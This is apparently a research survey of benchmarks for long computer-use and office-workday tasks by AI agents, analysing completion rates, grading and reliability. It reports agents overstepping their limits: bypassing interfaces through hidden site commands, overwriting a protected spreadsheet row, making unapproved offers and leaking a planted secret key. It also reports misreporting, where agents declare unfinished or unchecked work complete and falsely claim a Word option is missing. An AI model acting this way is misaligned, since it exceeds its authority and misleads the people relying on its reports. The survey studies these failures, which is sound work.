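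Binary completion is a severe measure on long tasks because it requires an agent to pass every checkpoint. If an agent had the same independent chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, it would need a 94.3% chance on each to complete 20.6% of tasks, because 0.943²⁷ ≈ 0.206. With a 54.8% chance on each, it would almost never complete a task. Opus 4.8's successes must therefore be concentrated in certain tasks, with other tasks left far from done.

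Completing tasks was also expensive. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempted task and roughly $350 per completed task. GPT-5.5 cost about $25.50 per attempted task and just under $200 per completed task.

### Completion falls as tasks get longer

*OSWorld 2.0* also groups the tasks by the time a person needs and reports binary completion for four models.

| Estimated human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
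|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Over 163 minutes | 17 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 completed 14 of the 70 tasks shorter than 137 minutes but only one of the 38 longer ones, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Partial scores stayed high on the longest tasks, so the agents were making progress but not finishing.

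The step budget does not seem to be the main reason. XLANG had GPT-5.5 label the behaviour in reports of the runs, and people then checked the labels. A shortage of steps or time seriously limited Claude Opus 4.7 in 26 of its 108 runs but GPT-5.5 in only one, and GPT-5.5 also failed all the longest tasks. Both models stopped too early much more often, GPT-5.5 in 90 runs and Opus 4.7 in 86, usually by declaring the work finished without checking it properly. The models also spent less than 7% of their activity noticing and correcting their own mistakes.

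How long a task takes a person only partly predicts how hard it is for agents. Of the tasks that take a person under 30 minutes, 44% were hard for agents, with average scores below 0.3, and only 11% were easy. Judging by the percentages, there were only 9 or 18 such tasks. XLANG attributes this difficulty to demands that people hardly notice, such as closing a pop-up that moves or watching a video to check an edit.

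### When the task changes halfway through

One task in *OSWorld 2.0* has the agent act as an accountant preparing the month's purchase orders. A manager has posted budget limits and approved suppliers in a TeamChat channel, and the agent has to decide which requests to enter in a spreadsheet. While reading the requests, it receives a notification of an exception for a camera that the marketing team wants. Later, another message raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and names a different supplier. To get the spreadsheet right, the agent must notice each message, work out which of its decisions are now wrong, and change them.

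All three models that XLANG examined on this task failed. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 left that row alone but missed a late approval for a Salesforce purchase. MiniMax M3 missed the same approval, changed the protected row and entered requests that it should have left out. Only some of these errors come from the changing instructions, since GPT-5.5 could have overwritten the row even if all the messages had been there from the start.

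Completion rates don't show that mid-task messages make tasks harder. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each completed three of the ten tasks with such messages, or 30%, compared with about 13% to 14% of the whole benchmark. Their partial scores on these tasks were slightly below average, at 46.2% and 45.1%. Ten tasks are too few to determine the effect, and these ten may be easier in other respects. Running the same tasks with all the messages present at the start would isolate the effect, but XLANG reports no such comparison.

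In a visa task, the agent has to recognise that it needs to ask the user something. The bank certificate shows $12,000, but the programme costs $18,000, and the portal warns that it rejects applications with insufficient funds. In one run, the agent filled in all nine questionnaires, stopped before signing and asked for a new certificate. When the simulated user supplied one, the agent asked again, because the file was in a hidden folder with a random name and had the same account number and dates as the first. XLANG treats the second question as good judgment. But the folder was probably a by-product of the test's set-up, so the agent may have become suspicious of the simulation rather than of the applicant.

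### Which challenges stopped the agents

A low score on tasks with a certain feature does not show that the feature caused the failures. An agent might fail a visa task because it misread a date before it had any reason to ask the user. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore labels how three models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3) fared with each challenge in each task. There are ten types of challenge, including those already described, and one task can contain several.

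The label is Handled if the agent reached the challenge and dealt with it, even if it later failed the task. It is Blocked if the agent failed because of the challenge, and Untested if the agent never reached the challenge, failed for an unrelated reason or found a way around it. MiniMax M3 was Blocked by the changing messages in the purchase-order task. Claude Opus 4.7 Handled the need to ask in the visa task, and the other points it lost there were due to a fault in the grader.

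XLANG concludes that agents are weakest when they have to recover or track information that isn't stated outright. This includes inferring facts from old records, following many items at once, choosing between conflicting sources and keeping up with new messages. The raw scores suggest otherwise. GPT-5.5 had its lowest partial score, 37.5%, on tasks with a tutorial to follow, and it completed 20.5% of the tasks with conflicting sources, well above its average. The labels are better evidence about causes because they are based on what happened in each run. However, they depend on judgments about single runs, and an agent labeled Blocked might have failed later anyway.

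The Untested label matters most where agents avoid the interface. GPT-5.5 completed three of the six tasks with a moving screen, its best result for any challenge, but two of those successes don't show that it can cope with a moving screen. In one, a hotel site has a drifting advertisement whose close button has moved by the time the agent clicks. GPT-5.5 searched the site's code, found hidden commands and used them to open the booking page directly, which earned full marks. In the other, it passed a browser game by inserting a program that read the screen and pressed the keys.

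Such detours were common. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 together bypassed the visible interface in 72 of their 216 runs. Some runs also caused harm that the main score ignores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned full marks for uploading a software project, even though it published a secret access key with the code. The key was a fake that XLANG had planted, and a separate safety check caught the leak. Binary completion is therefore a strict measure of the requested result, but not of whether an employer would be happy with the agent's methods.

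### Scores since the launch

Scores rose quickly after June, but comparing them requires knowing the metric, the release and the set of tasks. Epoch AI charts binary completion, whereas Steel.dev, a site that collects published agent scores, ranks by partial score. The two metrics can rank agents differently. Simular's agent Sai leads Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 on partial score, 73.0% to 66.9%, but trails it on binary completion, 28.3% to 32.0%.

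The first large rise came with Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic introduced on 24 July (*System Card*, 2026). Steel.dev lists Anthropic's own result as a partial score of 70.6%, averaged over five runs. OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra but no binary score. It also estimates that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Claude Fable 5.1 followed in September with a partial score of 77.9% and binary completion of 41.7%, according to the software company Vellum's copy of Anthropic's results table. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 lists computer use among the areas that improved most. Snorkel AI, which helped XLANG with the benchmark, reports a higher binary score of 44.3% for Opus 5 on its *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard.

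| Agent | Binary completion | Partial score | Tasks and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | June release, run by XLANG |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI, lower entry |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI, higher entry |
| Claude Opus 5 | not published | 70.2% | August release, offline subset |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.6% | 75.4% | Anthropic's table for Fable 5.1 |
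| GPT-6 Astra | not published | 72.6% | August release, offline subset |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | August release, modified tasks and grading |

XLANG changes tasks, websites and grading between releases, and advises comparing results only within one release. OpenAI used the August release but ran only the tasks that work without internet access. It also notes in footnotes that the Fable 5.1 system card used modified tasks and grading. Fable 5.1's score of 77.9% therefore does not show that it is better than GPT-6 Astra, which scored 72.6%, although Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) ranks the two in a single column. The only fair comparison with Astra in the table is with Opus 5, which scored 70.2% on the same offline tasks, 2.4 points below Astra.

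Older models' scores give an idea of how much the conditions matter. Opus 5 rose 4.8 points, from 70.6% in Anthropic's earlier result to 75.4% in the table for Fable 5.1, and Claude Fable 5 rose 6.8 points, from 66.1% to 72.9%, though neither model had changed. In the same table, Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5 by only 2.5 points on partial score and 2.1 on binary completion.

Snorkel AI lists Opus 5 twice at its maximum reasoning setting, with binary scores 13 points apart, and doesn't explain the difference. The higher score, 44.33%, matches 43 successes out of 97 tasks but no whole number out of 108, so that run probably left out 11 tasks. Counting those 11 as failures would lower the score to 39.8%, close to Anthropic's figure.

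Even with these uncertainties, the improvement since June is large. With both models at maximum reasoning, Opus 5's lowest binary score is about one and a half times Opus 4.8's best, and its highest is more than double. Cheaper models have also improved. MiniMax M3 completed 4.6% of the tasks in June, and Snorkel AI's leaderboard lists the later M3.1 Flash at 26.9%, but no agent on these lists completes half of the workflows.

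Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest public models of late 2026, had no scores on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page on 5 December. The same page shows them leading another benchmark of long professional tasks, Agents' Last Exam V1.1, with pass rates of 46.9% and 47.5%. Those results are only indirect evidence of how they would do on OSWorld 2.0, because most Agents' Last Exam tasks rely mainly on tools other than graphical software.

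### Why 83.5% became 20.6%

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified and 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that high scores on short tasks overstate real progress. That is better supported than the narrower conclusion that agents handle single applications well and fail when they have to combine several. But at least four things changed between the two benchmarks, and neither conclusion separates their effects on the score.

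Grading accounts for some of the drop, because an agent fails an OSWorld 2.0 task if it misses even one of about 27 checkpoints. With the benchmark's partial score in place of its binary score, the drop is 29 points instead of 63. That comparison understates the drop, because the partial score gives credit for tasks the agent never finished.

Length could explain anything from most of the fall to more than all of it, depending on how one measures it. The constant-success model from the WindowsWorld comparison gives a rough estimate. OSWorld tasks take agents about 30 actions. Opus 4.8 averaged 190.5 actions on the new tasks when it took them one at a time, and 481.8 when it could batch them. The model then predicts:

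0.835^(190.5 / 30) ≈ 32%, compared with an actual 18.5%

0.835^(481.8 / 30) ≈ 5.5%, compared with an actual 20.6%

Using human time instead of the number of actions (1.6 hours against two minutes) gives a prediction of only 0.02%. The actual results lie between the two predictions, so they could have another cause but don't need one. A struggling agent also takes more actions, so the number of actions partly reflects difficulty. The duration table is a more direct check. Even on tasks under 45 minutes, the best of the four models completed only 24%, though most of those tasks are still far longer than the original ones.

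OSWorld 2.0 also adds software for mechanical design, circuit boards, music notation and medical images, which few people could use without training. GPT-5.5 completed only 2 of the 30 tasks that involve editing images, video, audio or 3D models.

Of the four explanations, the use of multiple applications has the weakest support. About 35% of the tasks require only one application, and XLANG does not publish separate success rates for them. The closest substitute is XLANG's label for the 46 tasks that require the agent to reconcile facts from several sources, such as emails, documents and websites.

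| | Several sources (46 tasks) | All other tasks (62) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6 completed (13.0%) | 8 completed (12.9%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 completed (13.0%) | 9 completed (14.5%) |

The figures for the other tasks are each model's total minus the first column. Completion hardly differs between the two groups, and both models had slightly higher partial scores on the tasks with several sources than on the whole benchmark. The groups are not matched for length or software, so difficult single-application tasks could mask a modest cross-application effect. WindowsWorld's comparison of tasks with similar numbers of steps is more direct evidence of such an effect.

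In one of those single-application tasks, the agent had to rebuild the machine part, a support bracket, in the design program FreeCAD. The documented run took 202 steps, less than half as many as the expense claim, and all the information was in one drawing and one photograph. The agent read most of the holes and outer dimensions correctly but got the diameter of the main cylinder wrong. It scored 0.35, compared with 0.76 for the expense claim, which spanned five applications.

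## Simulated companies and workdays

In OSWorld 2.0's expense claim task, the agent has one assignment and deals with one simulated user, who only answers questions. Office workers usually have several duties at once and depend on colleagues for information or authority they lack. Some researchers therefore test agents in simulated companies with coworkers, rules, deadlines and forbidden actions. On two such benchmarks from late 2026, the best agents complete nearly 70% of workdays. On the benchmark that grades each duty separately, agents do most of the technical work correctly but sometimes make promises or decisions that are someone else's to make. An agent that completes a workday once may fail the same workday on its next attempt.

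### An imaginary software company

*The Agent Company* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary software start-up called TheAgentCompany and 175 tasks for its staff. The agent has a computer with a browser, a code editor and a terminal, and uses four internal websites for code, documents, project tracking and chat. It can message its coworkers, each of whom has a name, a role and responsibilities. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes their replies. In one finance task, the agent has to contact the right finance director to settle ambiguous questions.

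The best agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks (53 of 175) and had a partial score of 39.3%. TheAgentCompany's partial score differs from OSWorld 2.0's. For each task, it is:

partial score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × F

F is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise, so an agent that earns 80% of the points without finishing scores 0.40. The two published figures imply that the agent earned about 48% of the available points on average, and about 26% on the tasks it did not complete. The 48% is more comparable to OSWorld 2.0's partial scores, which give no bonus for finishing.

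The benchmark dates from December 2024, but Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared in 2025, so the 30.3% comes from a later revision of the paper. That score is now mainly of historical interest because it predates all the models in the workday results below. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) uses TheAgentCompany as the base for a benchmark with a large set of tools. *WorkWorlds* (2026) objects that TheAgentCompany, like EnterpriseOps-Gym, creates or resets the environment for each task, so the tasks do not share one company state. The simulated company also has no history of past operations.

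### Dozens of tasks in one session

TheAgentCompany gives an agent one task at a time. *CORPGEN* (2026), by a team at Microsoft, interleaves at least 45 tasks in a session that lasts for hours and takes 500 to 1,500 steps or more. These are office tasks based on OSWorld, each with 10 to 30 dependent steps. Some tasks depend on the results of others, so the agent must keep checking which ones it can continue and which matter most.

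According to Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work*, the completion rate across three agent systems fell from 16.7% to 8.7% as the number of tasks rose from 12 to 46. Microsoft attributes the fall to four problems: the agent's memory fills up, details of one task interfere with another, the dependencies are complicated, and the agent must reprioritize at every step.

The size of the drop is hard to interpret. The percentages match 2 of 12 tasks and 4 of 46, which would mean the agents finished more tasks under the heavier load, but a smaller share. A six-hour session with 46 tasks also leaves less than eight minutes per task, so running out of time may explain some of the drop.

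Microsoft's own system, also called CORPGEN, adds daily plans, separate helper agents for complex operations, and a memory of completed tasks. It completed 15.2% of the 46 tasks. Microsoft reports this as a 3.5-fold improvement over the baseline systems' 4.3%, but elsewhere it gives a baseline of 8.7% for the same load. These percentages probably correspond to seven completed tasks for CORPGEN and either two or four for the baseline. The largest gain came from letting agents reuse records of similar tasks they had completed. Such records would probably help an agent with a single task too, so the gain is weak evidence that the system solves the problem of handling many tasks at once. *The Agent's First Day* (2026), which sends agents a stream of tasks with different priorities, found them particularly weak at learning from experience.

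### ORGWorld's nine-hour workday

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) combines several duties, colleagues and company rules in one test. The agent spends a nine-hour workday in each of 56 simulated companies, where it uses nine business systems and works with 15 simulated colleagues. The company handbook has 29 documents, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026).

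During the day, the agent answers routine requests by following the procedures in the handbook. It also has to keep a project moving across several departments. Only colleagues can complete the project's subtasks, so the agent has to work out what it has to do for whom, get each colleague to do their part, and use the results in later steps. New events can change what is most urgent while it works.

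Programs check the business outcomes, the timing and whether the agent did anything forbidden. The agent solves a workday only if it completes every required responsibility and takes no prohibited action.

Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the workdays (39 of 56) and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4% (31 of 56). Of the 18 models, 13 solved less than 20% (at most 11 days each). With only 56 days, the 95% confidence intervals are about 57% to 80% for Fable and 42% to 68% for Gemini, so the order of the top two is uncertain, though both clearly lead most of the other models.

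This all-or-nothing grading is as strict as OSWorld 2.0's, and it exaggerates differences between models. If a day had ten independent requirements (an invented number), an agent that met each one 96.4% of the time would solve 69.6% of days, while an agent that met each one 85% of the time would solve just under 20%. A model could therefore do most of its work correctly and still rank near the bottom.

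### Two workdays in detail

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) has 100 workdays in 60 occupations, with a language model playing the coworkers. The agent receives no task description. It starts with a job title, a folder of background documents and an inbox, and it uses workplace apps through tool calls instead of a graphical interface. The benchmark grades each duty and each prohibition separately. A pass rate for whole days can't show which demand an agent failed to meet.

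In one task, the agent is the programming director of a television station, and a network broadcast is about to displace a local football show. The agent has to revise the schedule and inform the departments that put it on air. At 4:05 p.m. an advertiser asks whether the show is still on at nine. The agent must tell her about the change by 6:30, but it may not offer her a replacement slot until the sales manager agrees in writing. It can learn this from her contract, which is among its files.

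GPT-6.2 Astra, the best agent on the benchmark, worked this day three times. On the first run, it updated the listings and told the right departments, but it also offered the advertiser a slot without approval, and she replied as if the slot were available. The agent later told her that no date was confirmed, but this did not undo the offer. The run met 9 of the 12 checks. The second run met all 12, and the third failed only because of another unapproved offer.

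Another task pressures the agent to answer too soon. The agent is a financial analyst who owes the chief financial officer a slide deck for the board by 4 p.m. The head of marketing, who outranks the agent but has no authority to assign it work, wants it to confirm that a figure on the company's dashboard is wrong before she writes to the chief executive at 10 a.m. The colleague who knows how the company calculates the figure is in a meeting until 11, when he explains that it is correct. An agent that tells the head of marketing "Most likely yes" at 9:45 fails the task, even if its slides are good.

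Unlike in a real office, the clock in these simulations advances 30 seconds with each agent turn, however long the model takes to think. A missed deadline therefore means that the agent did things in the wrong order or waited too long, not that the model was slow.

### Unfinished work, promises and leaks

Barres and colleagues sort failures by whether the agent left work undone, overstepped its authority, or leaked something private. They also divide their 566 checks by source of difficulty. The last column of the table averages the results of the three strongest configurations, where a configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting.

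| What the check tests | Checks | Passed, average of 11 models | Passed, three strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical work that the agent can do alone | 238 | 92.8% | 96.1% |
| Duties that depend on other people | 254 | 76.3% | 89.2% |
| Discretion and fairness toward others | 74 | 61.3% | 74.1% |

Among days with both technical and organisational checks, the strongest agents had passed every technical check in 79% of those they failed. Their most common failure of discretion was hinting at a secret while refusing to share it. Giving models more time to reason led to 30% fewer failures to do something required, but only 10% fewer failures to hold back.

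The benchmark's design partly explains the gap between technical and organisational checks, because Barres and colleagues deliberately made the technical work easy and put the difficulty in the relationships between people. Their results show that agents can do easy office tasks and still handle the people around them badly, but not that judgment is generally harder for agents than technical work.

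Agents also leave much unfinished on harder technical work. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) places coding agents in a simulated engineering company with 26 colleagues, each of whom knows some of the requirements for a piece of software. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for new behaviour but completed fewer than 8% of the 101 assignments.

SWE-CoWork also includes a nearly paired comparison, in which two models, GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving, received the complete requirements at the start. They passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests than when they had to gather information from colleagues. They completed no more assignments, so gathering information was not the only obstacle. However, they completed so few assignments that an improvement would be hard to detect.

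The agents mostly asked the right people. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the colleague responsible, but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Agents often failed to follow up when a colleague put off answering. Of the requirements they reported as complete, 31% failed their tests. Agents in OSWorld 2.0, which does not simulate a company, also reported unfinished work as complete.

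These results don't show that people would do better. In CoworkerBench, 54 professionals took the agent's place, and those without an AI assistant passed only 6.2% of their workdays. The professionals were at a disadvantage because the company was new to them and the clock ran eight times faster than real time. On the days that allow a comparison, the average agent scored 26 points higher than the professionals, with and without assistants, on technical checks. It scored one point higher on checks of discretion and fairness, a difference that could easily be chance. Discretion is hard for both people and agents who are new to a company, and an employee with years there might do much better.

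### Success on every attempt

An agent that passes a workday once may have been lucky. τ-bench, a benchmark of conversations with simulated customers of a shop and an airline, introduced a measure for this called pass^k. It is the chance that all k independent attempts at a task succeed. The more familiar pass@k is the chance that at least one does. If an agent's chance of completing task i on one attempt is pᵢ, then:

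pass^k = the average of pᵢᵏ over all tasks

pass@k = the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ over all tasks

For example, if an agent has an 80% chance of completing each task, its pass^3 is 0.8³, or 51%, and its pass@3 is 99%. A developer who reports only pass@3 makes the agent look almost perfect.

The average success rate on a single attempt, pass@1, doesn't determine pass^k, because failures can be distributed differently across tasks. An agent that always completes half of the tasks and never completes the other half has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does an agent with an even chance on every task. The first agent's pass^20 is also 50%, but the second's is about one in a million.

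On CoworkerBench, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 68.2% of workdays on a single run. Over three runs, it passed 84.0% of them at least once and 50.0% every time. If it had the same chance of passing every day, those last two figures would be about 97% and 32%, so some days are reliably easy for it and others reliably hard. On the 34% of days that it passed in some runs but not others, a single test would mislead an employer. Repeating the runs can also change how models rank. Claude Fable 5.2 passed more days than Gemini 4 Carbon on a single run (57.3% against 55.3%) but fewer on all three (36.0% against 40.0%), although neither difference is large enough to be sure of.

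Three attempts at a task give only a rough estimate of an agent's reliability. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each of 507 business workflows 20 times in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. Their benchmark, ThinkingBox, covers online retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. A simulated user makes a request and reveals further facts only if the agent asks. The agent must follow the company's policy while looking up and changing records.

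In one type of workflow, an employee asks the agent to enrol them in their remaining onboarding courses. The agent must check which courses the employee already has, add the missing ones, and leave the support ticket pending until the employee finishes. Programs inspect the records, and the run fails if the agent enrols the employee twice or closes the ticket early. The workflows average only 4 to 9 actions, depending on the business, so length explains little of the unreliability.

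The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, gives the average success rate on the workflows that a model failed at least once in 20 attempts.

| Model | One attempt (pass@1) | All 20 attempts (pass^20) | Average on the other workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 36% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 46% |

Claude Opus 5 is 9 points ahead of Kimi-K3 on a single attempt but 30 points ahead when all 20 attempts must succeed. It completes nearly half of the workflows every time and does rather badly on the rest. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.4% of the workflows at least once but seldom completes them consistently. Opus 5's pattern is more useful to a company, provided the company can tell in advance which workflows the model completes reliably.

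Li, Ko and colleagues found that many failed runs ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records, so neither the agent's closing message nor its tool calls would reveal the mistake.

A pass^20 of 47.5% can also make an agent seem more reliable than it is, because it measures 20 repeats of the same workflow from the same starting point, while a support desk handles different requests. For 20 workflows drawn at random from ThinkingBox, the chance that Opus 5 would complete them all is about 0.665²⁰, or 0.03%. Companies can still tolerate some errors if people catch them.

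### Whether simulated colleagues behave like real ones

Designers of a simulated company have to decide how helpful its staff are, how quickly they reply and which mistakes matter. Agents may therefore be tested on the designers' idea of office life rather than real office work. Experiments that put real people in the simulated roles suggest that this concern is partly justified.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-4o agent on τ-bench's retail tasks. When they changed only the model that played the customer, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then recruited people to play the customer on 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels based on how many of five simulated runs the agent had completed.

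With American participants, the agent succeeded on 30.8% of attempts at the hardest tasks, where it had failed all five simulated runs. Some of that difference arises because the tasks were chosen for their failures, since a task with a 30% chance of success will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded on only 39.0% of attempts with real people. Selection can't explain that drop, because chance alone should have moved the rate up toward the overall average of about 68%. Language models were therefore easier customers than people on those tasks, although three tasks per level is a small sample.

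The likely reason is that simulated people are too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulators gave more information at the start and pushed back less when a conversation went wrong. If simulated colleagues are similarly cooperative, workday scores may be too high. Scores could also be too low, because a real office has safeguards that the simulation lacks. CoworkerBench's colleagues act only when the agent's actions reach them or when the script requires it, whereas a real sales manager might overhear a bad offer and call the advertiser.

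Designers can partly control how simulated colleagues behave. CoworkerBench gives each colleague rules about what to reveal or refuse, and a program discards any run in which a scripted event fails to happen. Barres et al. had three different models play the colleagues on 30 of the tasks and found no significant change in the scores of the three agents they tested. The results therefore seem more repeatable than τ-bench's, but all three models could be more patient than a busy person. ORGWorld's colleagues follow scripts written in advance, which should make them more predictable but less realistic.

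The companies' rules and duties are harder to check than the colleagues' manners. Xu and colleagues took ideas for TheAgentCompany from O\*NET, but also from their own work experience and language models. In *AutoBuddy* (2026), a language model expands a short specification into a profile of the whole simulated organisation. A company made this way may reflect written descriptions of office work more than the work itself.

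The most direct evidence comes from CoworkerBench, whose realism the professionals rated at 3.8 out of 5 on average. They also explained 286 of the checks they had missed, and said they would, or probably would, have met 204 of them in their own jobs. This suggests that most of the rules are recognisable, but in the other 29% of cases the professionals might have done the same thing at work. Language models' judgements also conflict with some of the rules. When Claude Fable 5.2 judged the television task without seeing the checks, it approved the unauthorised offer because "the slot is hers to schedule". This contradicts the contract, but a less strict station might well take the same view.

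The selection of tasks also affects the scores. Coding agents generated 3,354 candidate workdays, and CoworkerBench includes only those that at least one of four models failed at least once. A random sample of the candidates would probably have produced higher scores, so the 68.2% is a poor estimate of how many real workdays an agent could handle. The finding that GPT-6.2 Astra passes some days on one run and fails them on the next is more reliable, because the rules and the starting situation are the same each time.

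## Agents tested on the tasks of real users and employers

Some studies take their tasks or judgments from people with a stake in the result, such as an employer, the maintainers of a software project, or users, rather than from simulated companies. The best agents complete at most about half of these tasks, and often far fewer. People also reject much of the work that automatic tests accept. Benchmark rankings match people's judgments fairly well in some comparisons and badly in others. These studies are closer to real use than most benchmarks, but none isolates the effect of moving between applications.

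### An employer's standard

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave AI agents three tasks that people there had done, mostly from his own work, and the agents failed all three (*How close is AI to taking my job*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger test made up of work the staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The agent has to find the background information and choose its tools, as an employee would. Reviewers grade the result by hand against a rubric, a list of requirements that they would also apply to a colleague's work. The score is the share of requirements met, and 100% means that Epoch would be happy to let AI take over the task.

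In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% each. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models and found that none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The best result was on a data centre analysis task, where two Claude models met the lower standard of a contractor.

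Fable 5.2's average score of 82% may overstate how much of the job it can do, since Hong and colleagues suspect that agents collect many of their points on the easier requirements. In October's round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This mistake could make the report worse than useless, however many of the other requirements it met. In a design task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's style, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

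Hong saw related weaknesses in November's research tasks. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to review its own work would probably not have helped much.

No model met the standard on any task, partly because of which tasks remain in the test. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once agents can do them, agents will always seem unable to do the rest. The removed task also provides some of the best evidence in these studies that agents are useful, because the agent's success led an employer to change how it works.

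### Whether maintainers would merge the patches

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines whether maintainers would accept patches that pass SWE-bench's tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, paid four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 patches by five models. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers reviewed them all on GitHub, as they do with real contributions, and did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

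The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treats the 32% rejection rate as noise in the reviewers' decisions and divides every model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%.

Before this adjustment, the share of patches that maintainers would merge was on average 34.9 percentage points below the share that passed the tests, and afterwards it was 24.2 points below. These gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass.

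The adjustment depends on only 47 patches, and METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the 68%. That figure's 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which puts the adjusted merge rate between just under 30% and just over 40%. So a gap remains, but its size is less certain than METR's standard error of 2.7 points suggests.

Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not fix the problem or had bugs, some broke other code, and others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model in ways the test scores could not reflect. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers would merge hardly rose, but many more patches passed the tests and were rejected only for code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic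 models.

The comparison with human programmers is unequal because a human patch had usually gone through comments and revisions before the project merged it, while the agents had a single attempt and no feedback. METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, so it doesn't treat the rejections as a limit on what agents can do. The maintainers were lenient in one respect, as they ignored missing tests that they would normally ask for, but they may also have recognised some of the human patches from their own projects.

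METR assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers write such tests to check one particular change, so the tests can reject other valid solutions. To check its assumption, METR had the maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 issues. They found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch, and correcting for this barely changes the results.

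The evidence that the gap is widening is weaker. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates, but the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes only the models that were the best at their release. The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. SWE-bench Verified scores have risen since then, and METR's data don't cover how many of the newer models' patches a maintainer would accept.

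### Tasks that users chose for themselves

In *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), eight blind people used an agent called OLLA in their everyday computer work for three weeks. They chose the tasks themselves, whereas Epoch AI and METR chose the tasks for the agents they tested. OLLA ran on GPT-5 and worked with screen readers, which read the contents of a screen aloud. The participants gave it 1,258 commands in 12 desktop applications, most of them in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote.

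Four annotators worked out the steps each command required and then graded the runs. GPT-5 completed 661 commands (52.5%), partly completed 431 and failed 166. It got through an average of 68.3% of the steps in the partly completed commands. Counting failures as zero, its average progress over all commands was about 76%, so the completion rate again understates how far the agent got.

The researchers' examples are small requests within one application, such as inserting a table or changing a font. Nearly half of the commands still did not succeed, which shows that agents can do badly on real tasks even when they don't have to carry anything between applications. In 147 of the 597 unsuccessful runs, GPT-5 tried something the screen did not support, such as clicking a control that did not exist. In 128, it failed to reach a control behind a menu or dialog. For example, agents could choose Word's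 ready-made narrow margins but had trouble with custom ones, and in one run the agent wrongly reported that Word had no such option. A false report like this is especially bad for blind users, because checking it means searching through the same menus they wanted the agent to handle.

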